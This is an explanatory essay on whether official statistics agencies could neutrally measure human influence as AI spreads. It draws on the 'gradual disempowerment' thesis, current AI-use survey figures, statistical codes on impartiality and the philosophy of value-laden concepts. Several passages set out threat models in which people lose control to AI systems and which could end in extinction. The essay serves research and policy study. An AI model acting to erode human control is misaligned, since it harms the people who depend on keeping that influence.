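# Neutrality in official statistics and the measurement of human influence

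## The proposal to measure human influence, and what agencies count now

Official statistics are figures that public bodies compile and publish under law and professional codes such as the United Nations' Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics. Familiar examples include unemployment, inflation and gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what an economy produces in a given period). A statistical agency is a public body that mainly produces such figures. The US Census Bureau describes itself as the federal government's largest statistical agency in *Census Bureau Releases New Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data* (Newsroom America, 2026). Eurostat compiles figures for the European Union, and the Office for National Statistics (ONS) does so for the United Kingdom.

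Statistical agencies sometimes take on new subjects. Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) want society to track how much influence people keep over economic, political and cultural decisions as AI systems take over more of the work.

### How a subject becomes a figure

An indicator is a regularly published figure that readers take to show the state of something larger. The unemployment rate counts people who have no job and are looking for one, and ministries and newspapers read it as a sign of how the whole labour market is doing. Many indicators are based on a survey question, which the agency asks in the same words to every person or business in a sample.

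The work usually begins with a request from users such as ministries, central banks, firms or researchers. The agency's staff then define the concept by deciding what counts as a case. They write a question that ordinary respondents can answer, test it, collect the answers and release the result on a fixed date.

The Census Bureau followed these steps for AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers nonfarm businesses with employees. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)* defines AI as computer systems and software able to do tasks that normally require human intelligence, "such as decision-making, visual perception, speech recognition, and language processing". To make substantive changes to the survey, the Bureau applies to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that approves federal surveys, and the public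 has 30 days to comment, according to *Census Bureau seeks public input on expanded business survey*. When the Bureau sought approval to repeat a longer set of AI questions, it left their final length open until it had finished cognitive testing, in which trial respondents explain how they understand each question. The earlier set had added ten minutes to the survey, *Census Wants to Keep Asking Businesses About the Future* reports.

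The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) puts the average time for the whole form at about nine minutes, so ten minutes is a lot. The sample holds roughly 1.2 million businesses in six panels of about 200,000, and each panel reports every 12 weeks for a year, so that new figures can come out every two weeks. The survey is voluntary. A question on a new subject therefore has to be one that a busy manager can understand at once and answer without looking anything up.

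### The gradual disempowerment thesis

The proposal to measure human influence comes from a larger argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) that people could gradually lose control of society, even without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or any AI system scheming for power. This differs from the usual picture of an AI catastrophe, in which a system suddenly seizes control.

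Kulveit and colleagues start from the view that economies, cultures and states now give people roughly what they want, though far from perfectly, for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose when they vote, strike, boycott or choose what to buy. The systems also need human labour and thought to run. Firms need workers, who then have wages to spend, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives even an autocratic government a reason to school its people and keep them fairly content. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than deliberate steering and is harder to notice, since nobody has ever seen a society without it.

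AI could end this dependence. If machines do most work better and more cheaply, wages stop being a source of spending power, and a firm that insists on close human oversight falls behind competitors that do not. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Culture has depended on people in a different way. Ideas have so far needed human minds to carry them, and a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. That limit would no longer apply once AI systems could produce, select and pass on content among themselves.

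People also can't count on one system to rescue another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, citizens would rely on the state without the state relying on them. The remedy for their weak economic position would therefore weaken their political position. Kulveit and colleagues describe the end of this process as disempowerment, a loss of human influence that they consider harmful, in which people would be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They think this could be irreversible and could plausibly lead to human extinction.

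The argument is a chain of conditional claims about the future, and the long-run figures Kulveit and colleagues cite do not yet show a decline. Labour's share of US GDP has stayed at around 60% for more than a century, and consumer spending is fairly stable at around 70%. A sceptic could take this stability through repeated waves of mechanization as evidence against the thesis. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move into more complex ones, whereas AI may compete with people across nearly all mental work. Past data cannot settle this dispute, which is one reason to collect new data.

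Another reason is what they call relative disempowerment, a milder scenario in which people grow richer in absolute terms, through shareholdings or public transfers, while their part in economic decisions shrinks. GDP would rise throughout, so someone watching growth alone would see no cause for concern, although a falling labour share would give some warning.

### The proposed metrics

Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics for each of the three systems. For the economy, they start with the labour share, which anyone can already calculate from national accounts, and add an AI share of GDP, separate from labour and capital. To measure control over decisions, they suggest tracking the "fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems", how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how wealth is distributed between industries that rely heavily on AI and those that centre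 on people.

The first cultural metric is the share of widely consumed content created primarily by people rather than AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues would also track how common and how deep personal relationships between humans and AI systems become, and how cultural transmission changes as AI spreads. They want tests of whether AI models can sway people's emotions, write persuasive prose or invent new ideologies, and closer monitoring of how deployed AI systems influence their users. Such tests and monitoring examine software, which is a job for laboratories and AI institutes more than for a statistical agency.

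For politics, "Gradual Disempowerment" proposes measuring the complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether people can still understand the law. It also proposes measuring the role of AI systems in legal processes, policy formation and the security services, and how effectively ordinary democratic mechanisms influence outcomes. It calls for similar measures for research and education, and for early warning indicators for cases where a loss of human influence in one field contributes to a loss in another, for example through AI participation in lobbying.

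Some of these proposals would be much easier to turn into survey questions than others. Counting the human share of popular content is laborious but possible, once someone has defined "widely consumed". Measuring the fraction of major corporate decisions made by humans is harder, because a respondent would need to know which decisions are major, and whether a manager who approves a machine's recommendation without reading it has made the decision or the machine has. Nobody can measure the effectiveness of democratic mechanisms without first saying what effect a vote ought to have.

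Kulveit and colleagues concede that many of the systems in question have no external reference point to measure against. They also list as an open problem how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. Their list does not cover who should collect the figures.

### What agencies publish on AI

Official figures currently measure how many firms use AI, which is a simpler question. The U.S. Census Bureau has asked it in three different forms, which Willison (2026) compares in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The percentages below for the first form come from a Federal Reserve note (2026). Those for the other two come from the tabulation in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that tracks each release.

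| Period | Did the business, in the last two weeks, use … | Share of firms answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| Until November 2025 | AI "in producing goods or services" | about 9% at the end of June 2025 |
| November 2025 to October 2026 | AI "in any of its business functions" | 17.3% at the start, 24.6% at the end |
| From 19 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly AI, in any of its business functions | 24.2%, then 25.0% in the two weeks to 1 November 2026 |

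The wider survey question probably accounts for much of the apparent jump in late 2025. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share using AI was about 12% in September 2025 and about 30% by February 2026. Willison leaves a gap between the two lines on his chart because the series are not comparable. AI use was also growing, and the published figures don't show how much of the difference came from that growth and how much from the new wording.

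The Bureau's page on the survey gives Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, as the reason for the wording of the third form. The order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Its text, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, justifies the new term by the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in the first results after the change, but that no one has shown the new name to be the cause. The Bureau replaced the examples in the question at the same time, so even a proven effect of the wording could not be attributed to the name alone.

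The Census Bureau also collects more detail than a yes or no. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), published by the Bureau, describes a supplement on AI use in 15 business functions, including finance, human resources and marketing, with further questions on training, changes in workflow and new investment in technology. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Bureau working paper, uses that supplement to put AI use at 18% of firms between November 2025 and January 2026. The figure rises to 32% when weighted by employment, because large firms use AI more. The Bureau also publishes figures on future use, based on firms' own expectations. In the main survey, between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months.

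In the European Union, 20% of enterprises with ten or more employees used AI technologies "to conduct their business" in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024, according to Eurostat figures from December 2025 reported in The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat*. National rates ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. Eurostat also breaks the total down by kind of use. The most common was analysing written language, at 11.8% of enterprises, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The European and American totals are not directly comparable because the American one includes the many firms with fewer than ten employees.

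Britain's ONS is preparing a thematic account of AI, which will regroup information around that subject while keeping to the principles of the national accounts, the bookkeeping system from which GDP comes. *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, last revised on 21 September 2026 and labelled "not official statistics", sets out the plan. It is meant to address the problem that AI is barely visible in economic data. The international rules behind current GDP figures, which date from 2008, count software and research as assets but do not mention AI explicitly. ONS staff have picked out product categories they consider relevant to AI and plan to estimate what AI contributes to the economy. They expect trouble with definitions and data, and with residency and economic ownership, the rules that decide which country's accounts an asset or a payment belongs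 in.

Agencies thus count, or plan to count, AI use, spending and output, but none of these measures shows who decides. For example, a lender where an employee asks a chatbot to polish an advertisement would answer yes to the Census Bureau's question, and so would a lender whose software approves or refuses every loan without human review. If every firm of the first kind turned into one of the second, the national percentage would stay the same. The Bureau's definition of AI includes decision-making, and its examples include "decision making systems", but the question does not separate them from voice recognition. A rising percentage is also poor evidence that people are losing influence, since a firm may use AI every day to help its staff make better decisions of their own.

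The figures that Kulveit and colleagues want would fill that gap, but in the theory behind them, what they would measure is a step towards catastrophe. Statistical agencies owe their users figures that are both relevant and impartial. Would they regard indicators of human influence as advocacy? And would a more neutral concept, such as organizations' use of automated decision systems, be more likely to be included in official statistics?

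## What the rules on relevance and impartiality require

An agency asked for figures on human influence would have to weigh the request against its professional codes. The code with the widest reach is the United Nations' Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, a list of ten short rules. The Conference of European Statisticians drew up the list in 1991, and ministers adopted it in the UN's Economic Commission for Europe a year later, according to the UN Secretary-General's report *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2023). The UN Statistical Commission, in which member states agree on statistical standards, adopted it for worldwide use in 1994 with a new preamble. The General Assembly endorsed it in January 2014, so the principles now have the backing of governments as well as statisticians.

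### Principle 1 and its terms

The current text of Principle 1 in the United Nations Statistics Division's *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* requires both relevance and impartiality. Agencies are to compile statistics "that meet the test of practical utility" and make them available "on an impartial basis", out of respect for citizens' entitlement to public information. The principle defines the subject matter broadly, as the "economic, demographic, social and environmental situation", and makes no exception for contested subjects.

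The United Nations (2015) defined the terms of Principle 1 in separate implementation guidelines, drawn up with experts from a dozen countries. Relevance means the degree to which statistics meet the needs of current and potential users. Practical utility also requires that the figures be of suitable quality and in a form that people can use easily and correctly. A figure that nobody can measure reliably would therefore lack practical utility even if its subject were pressing, as would an accurate figure that nobody wants.

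Agencies learn what users need through advisory councils, satisfaction surveys and regular meetings. Because users want different things, the United Nations advises agencies to plan their work so they can judge between "competing user needs", and to set their priorities openly. The rules' mention of potential users matters for a new subject, because a figure that does not exist yet has no current users.

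To be impartial under the guidelines, agencies must develop, compile and disseminate statistics in a "neutral and unbiased manner" and treat all users equally. Neutrality is "determined by statistical considerations when deciding on choices of data and methods". For example, an agency should choose a sample because it will give an accurate result rather than a welcome one. Equal treatment is mostly about access. Everyone should get the figures at the same time, and if a ministry sees them early, the agency must limit that early access and disclose it.

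The guidelines treat professional independence as a means to objective information "free from any pressures from political or interest groups". This independence includes the agency's power to plan its own programme, select definitions, methods and data sources, and decide what to publish and when. It depends heavily on the head of the agency, whom a government should appoint and dismiss on professional grounds. This part of the guidelines does not define objectivity separately, though American rules do.

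The three ideas overlap, but one can hold where another fails. Suppose unemployment has risen a month before an election. A minister who orders the agency to hold the figure back violates its independence. If the agency's own staff hold it back because they like the government, they have not been impartial, even though nobody put pressure on them. If they publish on time, without pressure or favouritism, but the sample missed most young workers, the figure would be biased and therefore not objective.

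The United Nations applies independence and impartiality to the whole production process, but its guidance differs by stage. While an agency is developing a statistic, it should consult users about what they need and scientists about possible methods. Once it starts compiling and releasing data, its work "should be free from any interference". Some countries have separate bodies to advise on needs and on methods. Lithuania's Statistical Council brings together the main user groups, respondents and producers of statistics. Slovenia's Methodological Council, which draws on outside academics, reviews statistical methods and gives an opinion on new surveys. Users therefore have a recognized role in deciding what an agency should measure, but a much smaller role in deciding how.

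The UN does not expect agencies to follow every recommendation in the guidelines, and the principles take effect mainly through national laws. Azerbaijan's statistics law, for instance, repeats the phrase "on an impartial basis" almost word for word. Adopting the wording does not ensure that a country follows the principles, and by 2023 the Statistical Commission was openly discussing countries that did not comply.

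Its answer was an advisory board. The Commission supported the idea in 2023, and those the UN consulted wanted the board to avoid "a too-inquisitorial approach", according to the United Nations report. At its 2025 session, the Commission endorsed the board's establishment and terms of reference, under the name Consultative Advisory Board. It approved the list of members in March 2026 (United Nations Statistical Commission, *Report on the fifty-seventh session*, 2026). The board advises national statistical authorities and the Commission itself. The Commission has also endorsed work on newer guidelines, one set for policymakers and another for producers of statistics, so the explanations from 2015 may be revised or supplemented, though the ten principles still stand.

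### Codes in Europe and the United States

The European Union has turned similar ideas into binding law. The United Nations guidelines cite Regulation 223/2009 on European statistics, which the EU amended in 2024, as an example of a legal framework for independence and impartiality. They also cite the European Statistics Code of Practice, which uses much the same vocabulary as the UN in separate principles on professional independence and on impartiality and objectivity.

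The American rules are more detailed. The Office of Management and Budget's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (2024), which statisticians call the Trust Regulation, took effect on 10 December 2024. It binds 16 federal statistical agencies and units (including the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Bureau of Justice Statistics) and the departments that house them. Congress called for such a rule in a 2018 law.

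Under this regulation, statistical information is relevant if it is "likely to be useful to policymakers and public and private sector data users". Statistical activities are objective if they are "accurate, clear, complete, and unbiased". Agencies must produce figures that are "impartial and free from undue influence and the appearance of undue influence". The Office of Management and Budget did not define "impartial" or "undue influence", so their meaning is somewhat open to dispute.

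The regulation uses the phrase "policy neutral" in its definition of a statistical press release, which must describe the data in a policy-neutral way and contain no policy pronouncements. A release can report that unemployment rose by half a point, but it can't add that the central bank should cut interest rates. The requirement covers only how an agency describes its results. The results themselves can bear on policy, and they could hardly be relevant if they didn't.

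The regulation was still in force in late August 2026, when NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026) described it as a current requirement. But NPR's reporting gives reason to doubt how much protection the regulation offers. On 18 August the Census Bureau published an unauthored report with claims about voting by non-citizens. NPR traced the report to a team with ties to a think tank founded by officials from President Trump's first administration. Robert Santos, who directed the Bureau under President Biden, called its publication an example of inappropriate influence. On 19 August the Commerce Department, which houses the Bureau, removed language against political interference from its own scientific integrity policy. The department and the Bureau did not respond to NPR's questions.

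Departments have until 10 December 2026 to revise any policies that hinder their statistical agencies, and inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs, are to lead reviews of compliance. Federal News Network's *OMB regulation sets standards for ‘trustworthy’ government statistics* (2024) reported that Nancy Potok, a former chief statistician of the United States, welcomed the regulation when it came out but said it remained to be seen whether anyone could enforce it. Events at the Commerce Department make that a fair question. The rest of this section covers what the regulation demands of an agency, which is separate from what a government lets the agency do.

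The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, publish a guide that has no legal force but goes further in places. Under the guide, *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (8th edition, 2025), an agency should not make policy recommendations or carry out substantive analyses of policies. It may give policy-neutral advice on what data exist and how good they are. The National Academies admit that the line between statistical analysis and policy analysis "is not always clear". Showing that poverty has risen among pensioners is normal work for an agency, but estimating how many pensioners a proposed benefit would lift out of poverty looks a lot like policy analysis.

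The guide also requires an agency to avoid "even the appearance" that anyone might be manipulating its collection, analysis or reporting for political or other purposes. Few users can check a statistic themselves, so they rely on the agency's reputation. Most surveys also depend on voluntary respondents, who expect the agency to have a legitimate need for every piece of information it asks for. An agency that looked partisan could lose both users and respondents, even if its figures were sound.

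### Where a statistic can be neutral or biased

People who call a statistic neutral or biased may be judging the choice of subject, the definition, the wording of a question, the method or the release. The codes treat these decisions differently, as unemployment statistics can illustrate.

| Decision | Example | Main rule from the United Nations | Main rule from the Office of Management and Budget |
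|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether to count unemployed people at all | Practical utility, after consulting users | Relevance: the agency decides what to publish and keeps in touch with users' needs |
| Definition | Whether a person who has given up looking for work counts | Professional independence in selecting definitions | Relevance for the content of a product; credibility and accuracy for the methods behind it |
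| Question wording | How an interviewer asks about looking for work | Professional considerations in collecting data | Credibility and accuracy: the agency determines its methods |
| Method | Whom to sample, and how to allow for people who don't answer | Statistical considerations only | Transparent and reproducible methods |
| Release | When the figure comes out, who sees it first and what the headline is | Equal access, and a clear distance from political statements | A schedule fixed in advance, and policy-neutral press releases |

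Definitions are harder to keep neutral than they look in the table. The unemployment rate is lower if an agency leaves out people who have given up looking for work. Governments usually prefer the lower figure and their opponents the higher one, so any definition the agency chooses will make a difference to somebody. But it can choose for reasons that would hold whichever side gained, such as whether interviewers can apply the definition consistently and whether it matches the concepts that other countries use, which is the subject of Principle 9. It should then publish the definition and explain any gap between what it measures and what users want to know.

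The same standard applies to question wording. An agency that asked people whether they had "failed to find work" would probably get different answers from one that asked whether they had looked for work in the past month. Cognitive testing, which the Census Bureau uses for its AI questions, is one way to settle such choices on statistical grounds. But the change from "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence" in the Bureau's business survey followed from an executive order, not from statistical considerations, so it fits poorly with the United Nations guidelines whatever its effect on the answers. The subject stayed the same, and few people would say that the new name made counting firms' AI use improper, so a statistic can be neutral in its subject even when its wording is not.

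The rules are firmest on methods and releases. The National Academies' examples of undue influence include attempts to dictate measurement methods, to delay a release or speed it up around an election, to suppress findings and to "spin" a press release. The Office of Management and Budget tells departments to let their statistical agencies publish without outside clearance of the content. It also bars departmental staff from commenting publicly on new figures until the agency has officially released them.

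### Does a subject have to be neutral?

These rules seem to mean that an agency should choose what to measure by its relevance to users' needs, and that impartiality applies to how it does the work. If so, an agency has no reason to avoid measuring a subject just because it is politically charged.

The wording of the codes supports this reading well. The United Nations ties neutrality to statistical considerations in the choice "of data and methods", and these can't settle the choice of subject. Whether an agency should count unemployed people or chess players depends on what people want to know, not on sampling theory. The American regulation likewise covers the decision about which statistical products to publish in its section on relevance, and lists objectivity as a separate responsibility.

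Official accounts of how statistics grew fit the same reading. In its preamble to the regulation, the Office of Management and Budget says the federal system expanded in the 19th century to meet "emerging information demands of the Nation" in fields such as tax, education and labour. In the 20th century, "new policy needs" added public health, energy and justice, among other fields. This short history was written by the office that oversees the agencies, and it covers only the subjects that were included, so it can't show whether officials rejected others as too political. But the office attributes the inclusion of these subjects to demand and does not suggest that they were uncontroversial.

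The unemployment rate shows that impartiality does not require a neutral subject. Almost everyone thinks unemployment is bad, people want to measure it largely because they want less of it, and parties fight elections over it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still publishes the rate every month. The definition contains no claim that unemployment is harmful or that the government should reduce it. Respondents only have to say whether they have a job and whether they have been looking for one. People who disagree about the causes and remedies can all use the answers. The Federal Reserve relies on employment figures when it sets interest rates, and a trade union may cite the same figures to argue that rates are too high.

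Crime is a harder case, because the word itself expresses disapproval. The Bureau of Justice Statistics can nevertheless publish figures on crime without deciding which acts deserve punishment, because it counts acts that legislatures have already made punishable. Many victims never go to the police, so a count of police records and a survey of victims may give very different pictures, and a politician can pick whichever suits the argument. But these problems of method and use don't give an agency a reason to avoid measuring crime.

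International practice is consistent with this. The United Nations Statistical Commission has poverty, drug use and well-being on the agenda for its 2027 session. In 2026 it extended until 2030 the mandate of an expert group on mapping slums and informal settlements, although few people would call "slum" a neutral word.

These examples show that a charged subject can be acceptable, even if it openly implies disapproval. But unemployment and crime both have definitions that staff can apply without forming their own view of what is harmful, and both have users on many sides of politics. A charged subject without those advantages might be less acceptable.

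### The case for a stricter reading

The regulation contains the best textual argument against the simple reading. Its section on objectivity requires agencies to disseminate impartial products "without limitation or selection to promote a particular policy position or group interest". "Selection" could be read to include the choice of subject. On that reading, an agency that published a great deal about the harms of immigration and nothing about its benefits would be selecting to promote a position, even if every table were accurate and every press release neutrally worded.

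The sentence probably has a narrower meaning. It requires agencies to publish their products "in a clear and complete manner", which suggests that the drafters were thinking of partial or one-sided publication of results. The Office of Management and Budget dealt with the choice of products elsewhere, under relevance. On this reading, an agency would break the rule if it ran a survey on immigration and released only the alarming results. But the wording also allows the wider meaning, and the example of the one-sided programme is convincing whatever the drafters intended, because an agency can mislead the public through what it decides to count.

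Other codes can also be read as covering the choice of subject. The United Nations wants agencies to develop, compile and disseminate statistics neutrally, and much of the choice of subject takes place during development. The National Academies include data collection in their warning against the appearance of manipulation. Most of their examples of undue influence concern methods and releases, but one concerns political appointees with authority over the "content" of an agency's data.

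Relevance can also favor some users over others, because users differ in how well they can make their needs known. A finance ministry or a large trade association can send economists to every consultation, but people who clean offices at night usually can't. Under the American regulation, an agency must consult officials of its parent department about which products to publish, but it consults Congress, state governments and other users as its head thinks appropriate. If agencies measured only what their most vocal users asked for, they would adopt those users' priorities. The National Academies want agencies to hear from organized constituent groups but not to be "beholden to a particular set of users".

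The dispute over citizenship in the 2020 census shows that a single proposed question can start a dispute over neutrality. The Trump administration pushed to include a question on citizenship, but the Supreme Court blocked the Census Bureau from adding it, according to Federal News Network. Citizenship is a legal status and much easier to define than unemployment. The dispute was about whether to ask about it in that census, at that government's urging. This would be hard to understand if impartiality applied only to how a subject is measured and not to the choice of subject, because then it would not apply until the Bureau had already decided to ask.

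Impartiality allows an agency to measure contested subjects, such as unemployment and crime, but limits its reasons for choosing them. An agency may take up a subject that a campaigning group has requested, since the National Academies list such groups among the users agencies should consult. It is a problem if the agency does so in order to help the campaign, or if it cannot give a better reason when accused of this. Even an agency with honest motives needs such a reason, because the rules also cover how its choices appear.

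An agency can protect itself by choosing subjects openly. It can publish its priorities, consult people who disagree with each other, and explain which decisions the figures would inform. The National Academies also suggest experimental series, which give an agency and its users time to evaluate a new product without disturbing existing ones. These steps would not satisfy a critic who thinks the subject is a pretext, but they would give the agency evidence that users with different aims wanted the same figure. The codes require little more than that when they leave the choice of subject to relevance.

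## Which parts of "disempowerment" are descriptions and which are judgements

Unlike unemployment and crime, disempowerment does not yet have a definition that an agency's staff can apply without judging what is harmful. Whether anyone could write one depends on how much of the word's meaning is description rather than judgement.

### Words that describe and judge at once

Philosophers call courage, treachery and brutality thick concepts, a phrase that the philosopher Bernard Williams introduced in 1985. A thick concept both describes and evaluates, whereas thin concepts such as good and wrong evaluate but describe very little. In a passage that the philosopher Scanlon quotes, Williams wrote that a thick concept often gives someone a reason to act, but that its use is also "guided by the world". Calling an act brutal criticises it, but the word also has to fit the facts, and people who have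 learned it can agree on whether it applies to a new case.

"Disempowerment" means that people have less power than before, and it also implies that they should not have lost it. A judge who retires gives up a great deal of power, but few people would say that retirement disempowered her.

R. M. Hare, another British philosopher, believed that speakers can separate the judgement in such words from the description. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, he admitted that languages rarely have a ready-made neutral word. But a speaker could still put "rude" in scare quotes and mean only the behaviour. A descriptive name can replace "disempowerment" only if Hare is at least roughly right.

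John McDowell objected that someone with no grasp of the sexual morality behind "chaste" could not predict which new cases its users would call chaste. If a neutral description picked out exactly the same cases, an outsider could learn the word just by watching what people apply it to, so McDowell concluded that no such description exists. His argument rests on an intuition about what outsiders could learn, though a plausible one, and disempowerment seems open to the same difficulty. Two people who agree that a driver always follows the route on her phone may disagree about whether the phone has disempowered her, because one of them sees nothing wrong with her doing so.

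However, an agency's definition does not need to match ordinary usage exactly. The official unemployment rate is useful even though it leaves out some people whom ordinary speakers would call unemployed. McDowell's argument is therefore a warning about construct validity, the degree to which an indicator measures what it is meant to measure. Staff might count the neutral substitute accurately and still miss some of the cases that worried people.

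### Values in evidence and in definitions

Values can also affect how much evidence people demand. In the 1950s Richard Rudner argued that scientists make a value judgement whenever they accept a hypothesis, because evidence never makes it certain and they have to decide how much is enough. Heather Douglas has since revived the argument. For example, fairly weak evidence may be enough to accept that a drug causes heart attacks, because overlooking the danger would be so serious. Likewise, someone who fears an irreversible loss of human influence would want an agency to announce a decline on weaker evidence than someone who fears needless regulation would.

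People usually reply that scientists can report how uncertain a finding is and let others decide what to do about it. Statistical agencies already do this when they publish margins of error, which works well for sampling errors. The approach works less well when the doubt is about what a manager meant by answering yes, because there is no standard formula for converting that doubt into a margin of error.

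Rudner's argument applies to any subject, but Alexandrova's *Can the science of well-being be objective?* describes a problem that arises only in some. She calls a statement a mixed claim if it reports a causal or statistical relation and uses at least one term whose definition presupposes a value judgement. "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is an example. Even researchers with excellent data on commuters must choose whether well-being means pleasant feelings, satisfaction with one's life, or functioning well, and that choice is partly about what is good for people. "AI use disempowers office workers" would also be a mixed claim.

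Alexandrova treats even unemployment as partly normative, because someone has to judge what counts as being involuntarily out of work. However, the official definition largely avoids that judgement.

The classic defence of value-free science against such cases comes from Ernest Nagel, who in 1961 distinguished appraising from estimating. People appraise when they endorse an ideal and judge something by it, and estimate when they take a standard as given and judge how far something meets it. A researcher could then turn a mixed claim into a conditional one, such as "if well-being means life satisfaction, long commutes lower it". Anyone who accepts the data can accept that sentence, whatever they think well-being is. In The Brains Blog's *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, Alexandrova grants that caution and a sensible preference for dividing the labour motivate this position.

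But she thinks it only moves the value judgements elsewhere, because somebody still has to choose the definition, and similar choices recur throughout the research. She also thinks that leaving these choices to philosophers or voters would waste what scientists have learned. Developmental psychologists, for example, consider attachment crucial to a child's well-being because they know how institutions harm orphans.

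Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, answers that researchers could adopt the definition most people in a community hold, or report how many people hold each one. Philosophers and elected officials could consult the scientists, so the scientists' knowledge would still be used. Peters also argues that values in a definition have the same role as values that set a research agenda, because both direct attention to one phenomenon over another. If so, choosing a definition is much like choosing a subject, and under the codes the choice of subject depends mostly on users' needs.

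For a statistical agency, Peters has the stronger argument in this exchange, because agencies already publish their definitions and a conditional claim is roughly a figure with its definition attached. Alexandrova warns of two dangers, inattention (failing to notice the values in a measure) and imposition (applying a view of well-being that the people concerned have good reason to reject). Peters thinks conditional wording guards against both. It probably does in a technical report, but a newspaper is likely to drop the condition and keep the measure's name. Readers who saw "Disempowerment up three points" would think something bad had happened, whatever the definition in the notes.

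Alain Desrosières, a French statistician and historian of statistics, argued that quantifying always means agreeing on a convention and then measuring, even when the resulting figure looks purely factual. This does not make statistics arbitrary, because a convention settles only what counts as a case. Once people have agreed whom to call unemployed, the count can still be wrong. If Desrosières was right, disempowerment shares its lack of a value-free definition with everything else that statisticians measure, but it also lacks a convention that people with different politics would accept.

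### Well-being and having a say

Well-being also once lacked such a convention, and it is a highly evaluative concept. Britain's ONS still started work on it long before 2025, when the UN's Economic Commission for Europe issued guidelines on measuring it.

Between 2010 and 2012 the ONS ran a national inquiry called "What matters to you?". It published possible measures and asked people whether the areas covered were complete and correct in scope, and whether the balance between objective and subjective measures was about right. The resulting set combines happiness, life satisfaction and a sense of meaning with measures such as life expectancy and educational achievement. Alexandrova thinks this arguably passes her test, which is to state the values in a measure, check whether findings hold under rival definitions and, if they don't, consult the people concerned.

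The consultation was still a weak form of what she recommends, which is discussion that includes a representative sample of the people affected. The ONS invited responses to an online questionnaire, so those who replied had chosen to. It also dealt with the experts' disagreement largely by including as many items as it practically could. This avoids choosing between the experts' views, but anyone who wants a single answer still has to choose. For example, in 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that high income improved people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. On those results, whether economic growth makes people better off depends on how one defines well-being. Kahneman later co-wrote a reanalysis that found happiness rising with income for most people, so the contrast is less sharp than it first seemed.

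A well-being figure can rise or fall, and an agency can publish it without agreement on a cause or a forecast. "Disempowerment" lacks this advantage because the word describes only a decline, so an agency that adopted the name would seem to have decided in advance what it would find.

The indicators for the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which governments adopted in 2015, already include an official measure closer to human influence. Indicator 16.7.2 is the share of people who believe that decision-making is inclusive and responsive. Both adjectives express approval, but interviewers don't need to use them. They ask respondents how much the political system allows people like them to have a say in what the government does and to have an influence on politics, and the agency counts the respondents' judgements.

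This indicator measures people's beliefs about their influence, which may differ from their actual influence. Citizens may feel that nobody listens to them just after their votes have changed a policy, or feel well represented by officials who approve whatever their software recommends. The questions also cover only politics, and no one could tell from a fall in the figure whether AI had contributed to it. Still, an agency that wanted to ask about influence could start from wording that has already been tested, and it would have a reason to use that wording that is unrelated to AI risk.

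### Five claims in one word

People who say that AI is disempowering humanity usually make five claims at once. A lender that hands its loan decisions to software can illustrate them.

| Claim | In the case of the lender | What an agency could do |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what makes the decision | Software refuses applications without human review | Observe it, after defining what counts as making a decision |
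| How this has changed | Staff decided most applications ten years ago | Observe it, after a contested choice of baseline and scope |
| What caused the change | The lender bought AI software to cut costs | Supply data from which researchers can estimate it |
| That the change is bad | Applicants have lost something they should have kept | Report what people think of it; the verdict is not a statistic |
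| That it may end in catastrophe | Many such changes add up to a permanent loss of control | Nothing directly, because this is a forecast |

The claim about who decides is the most descriptive, and it implies little on its own. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may keep the power to revise the arrangement or replace the system. They define meaningful agency as the practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the rules that govern AI. Some of this is also observable. A survey could ask the lender whether a rejected applicant can appeal to a person and how often such appeals succeed.

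A claim about change also requires choosing whose influence to measure, over what, and since when. Sienicki and Sienicki write human agency at a time *t* as H(t), a number between 0 (no meaningful agency) and 1 (strong human influence). They present it as shorthand, without a calibrated scale, and don't specify how influence is distributed among people. That distribution matters for any real indicator. If half the population scored 0.8 and the other half 0.2, the average would be 0.5, the same as in a society where everyone scored 0.5. Anyone who thinks the two societies differ in human influence needs a formula that gives some people's scores more weight, and the weights can't come from statistical theory. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that deciding which forms of influence matter and whose interests count involves normative judgement.

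The choice of starting date is just as awkward, because it might determine whether influence appears to have risen or fallen. Agencies routinely pick reference years for price indices, but changing the reference year does not turn a rise in prices into a fall. Compared with a period when many adults could not vote, people today may have gained influence over politics, even if they have lost some in the past five years.

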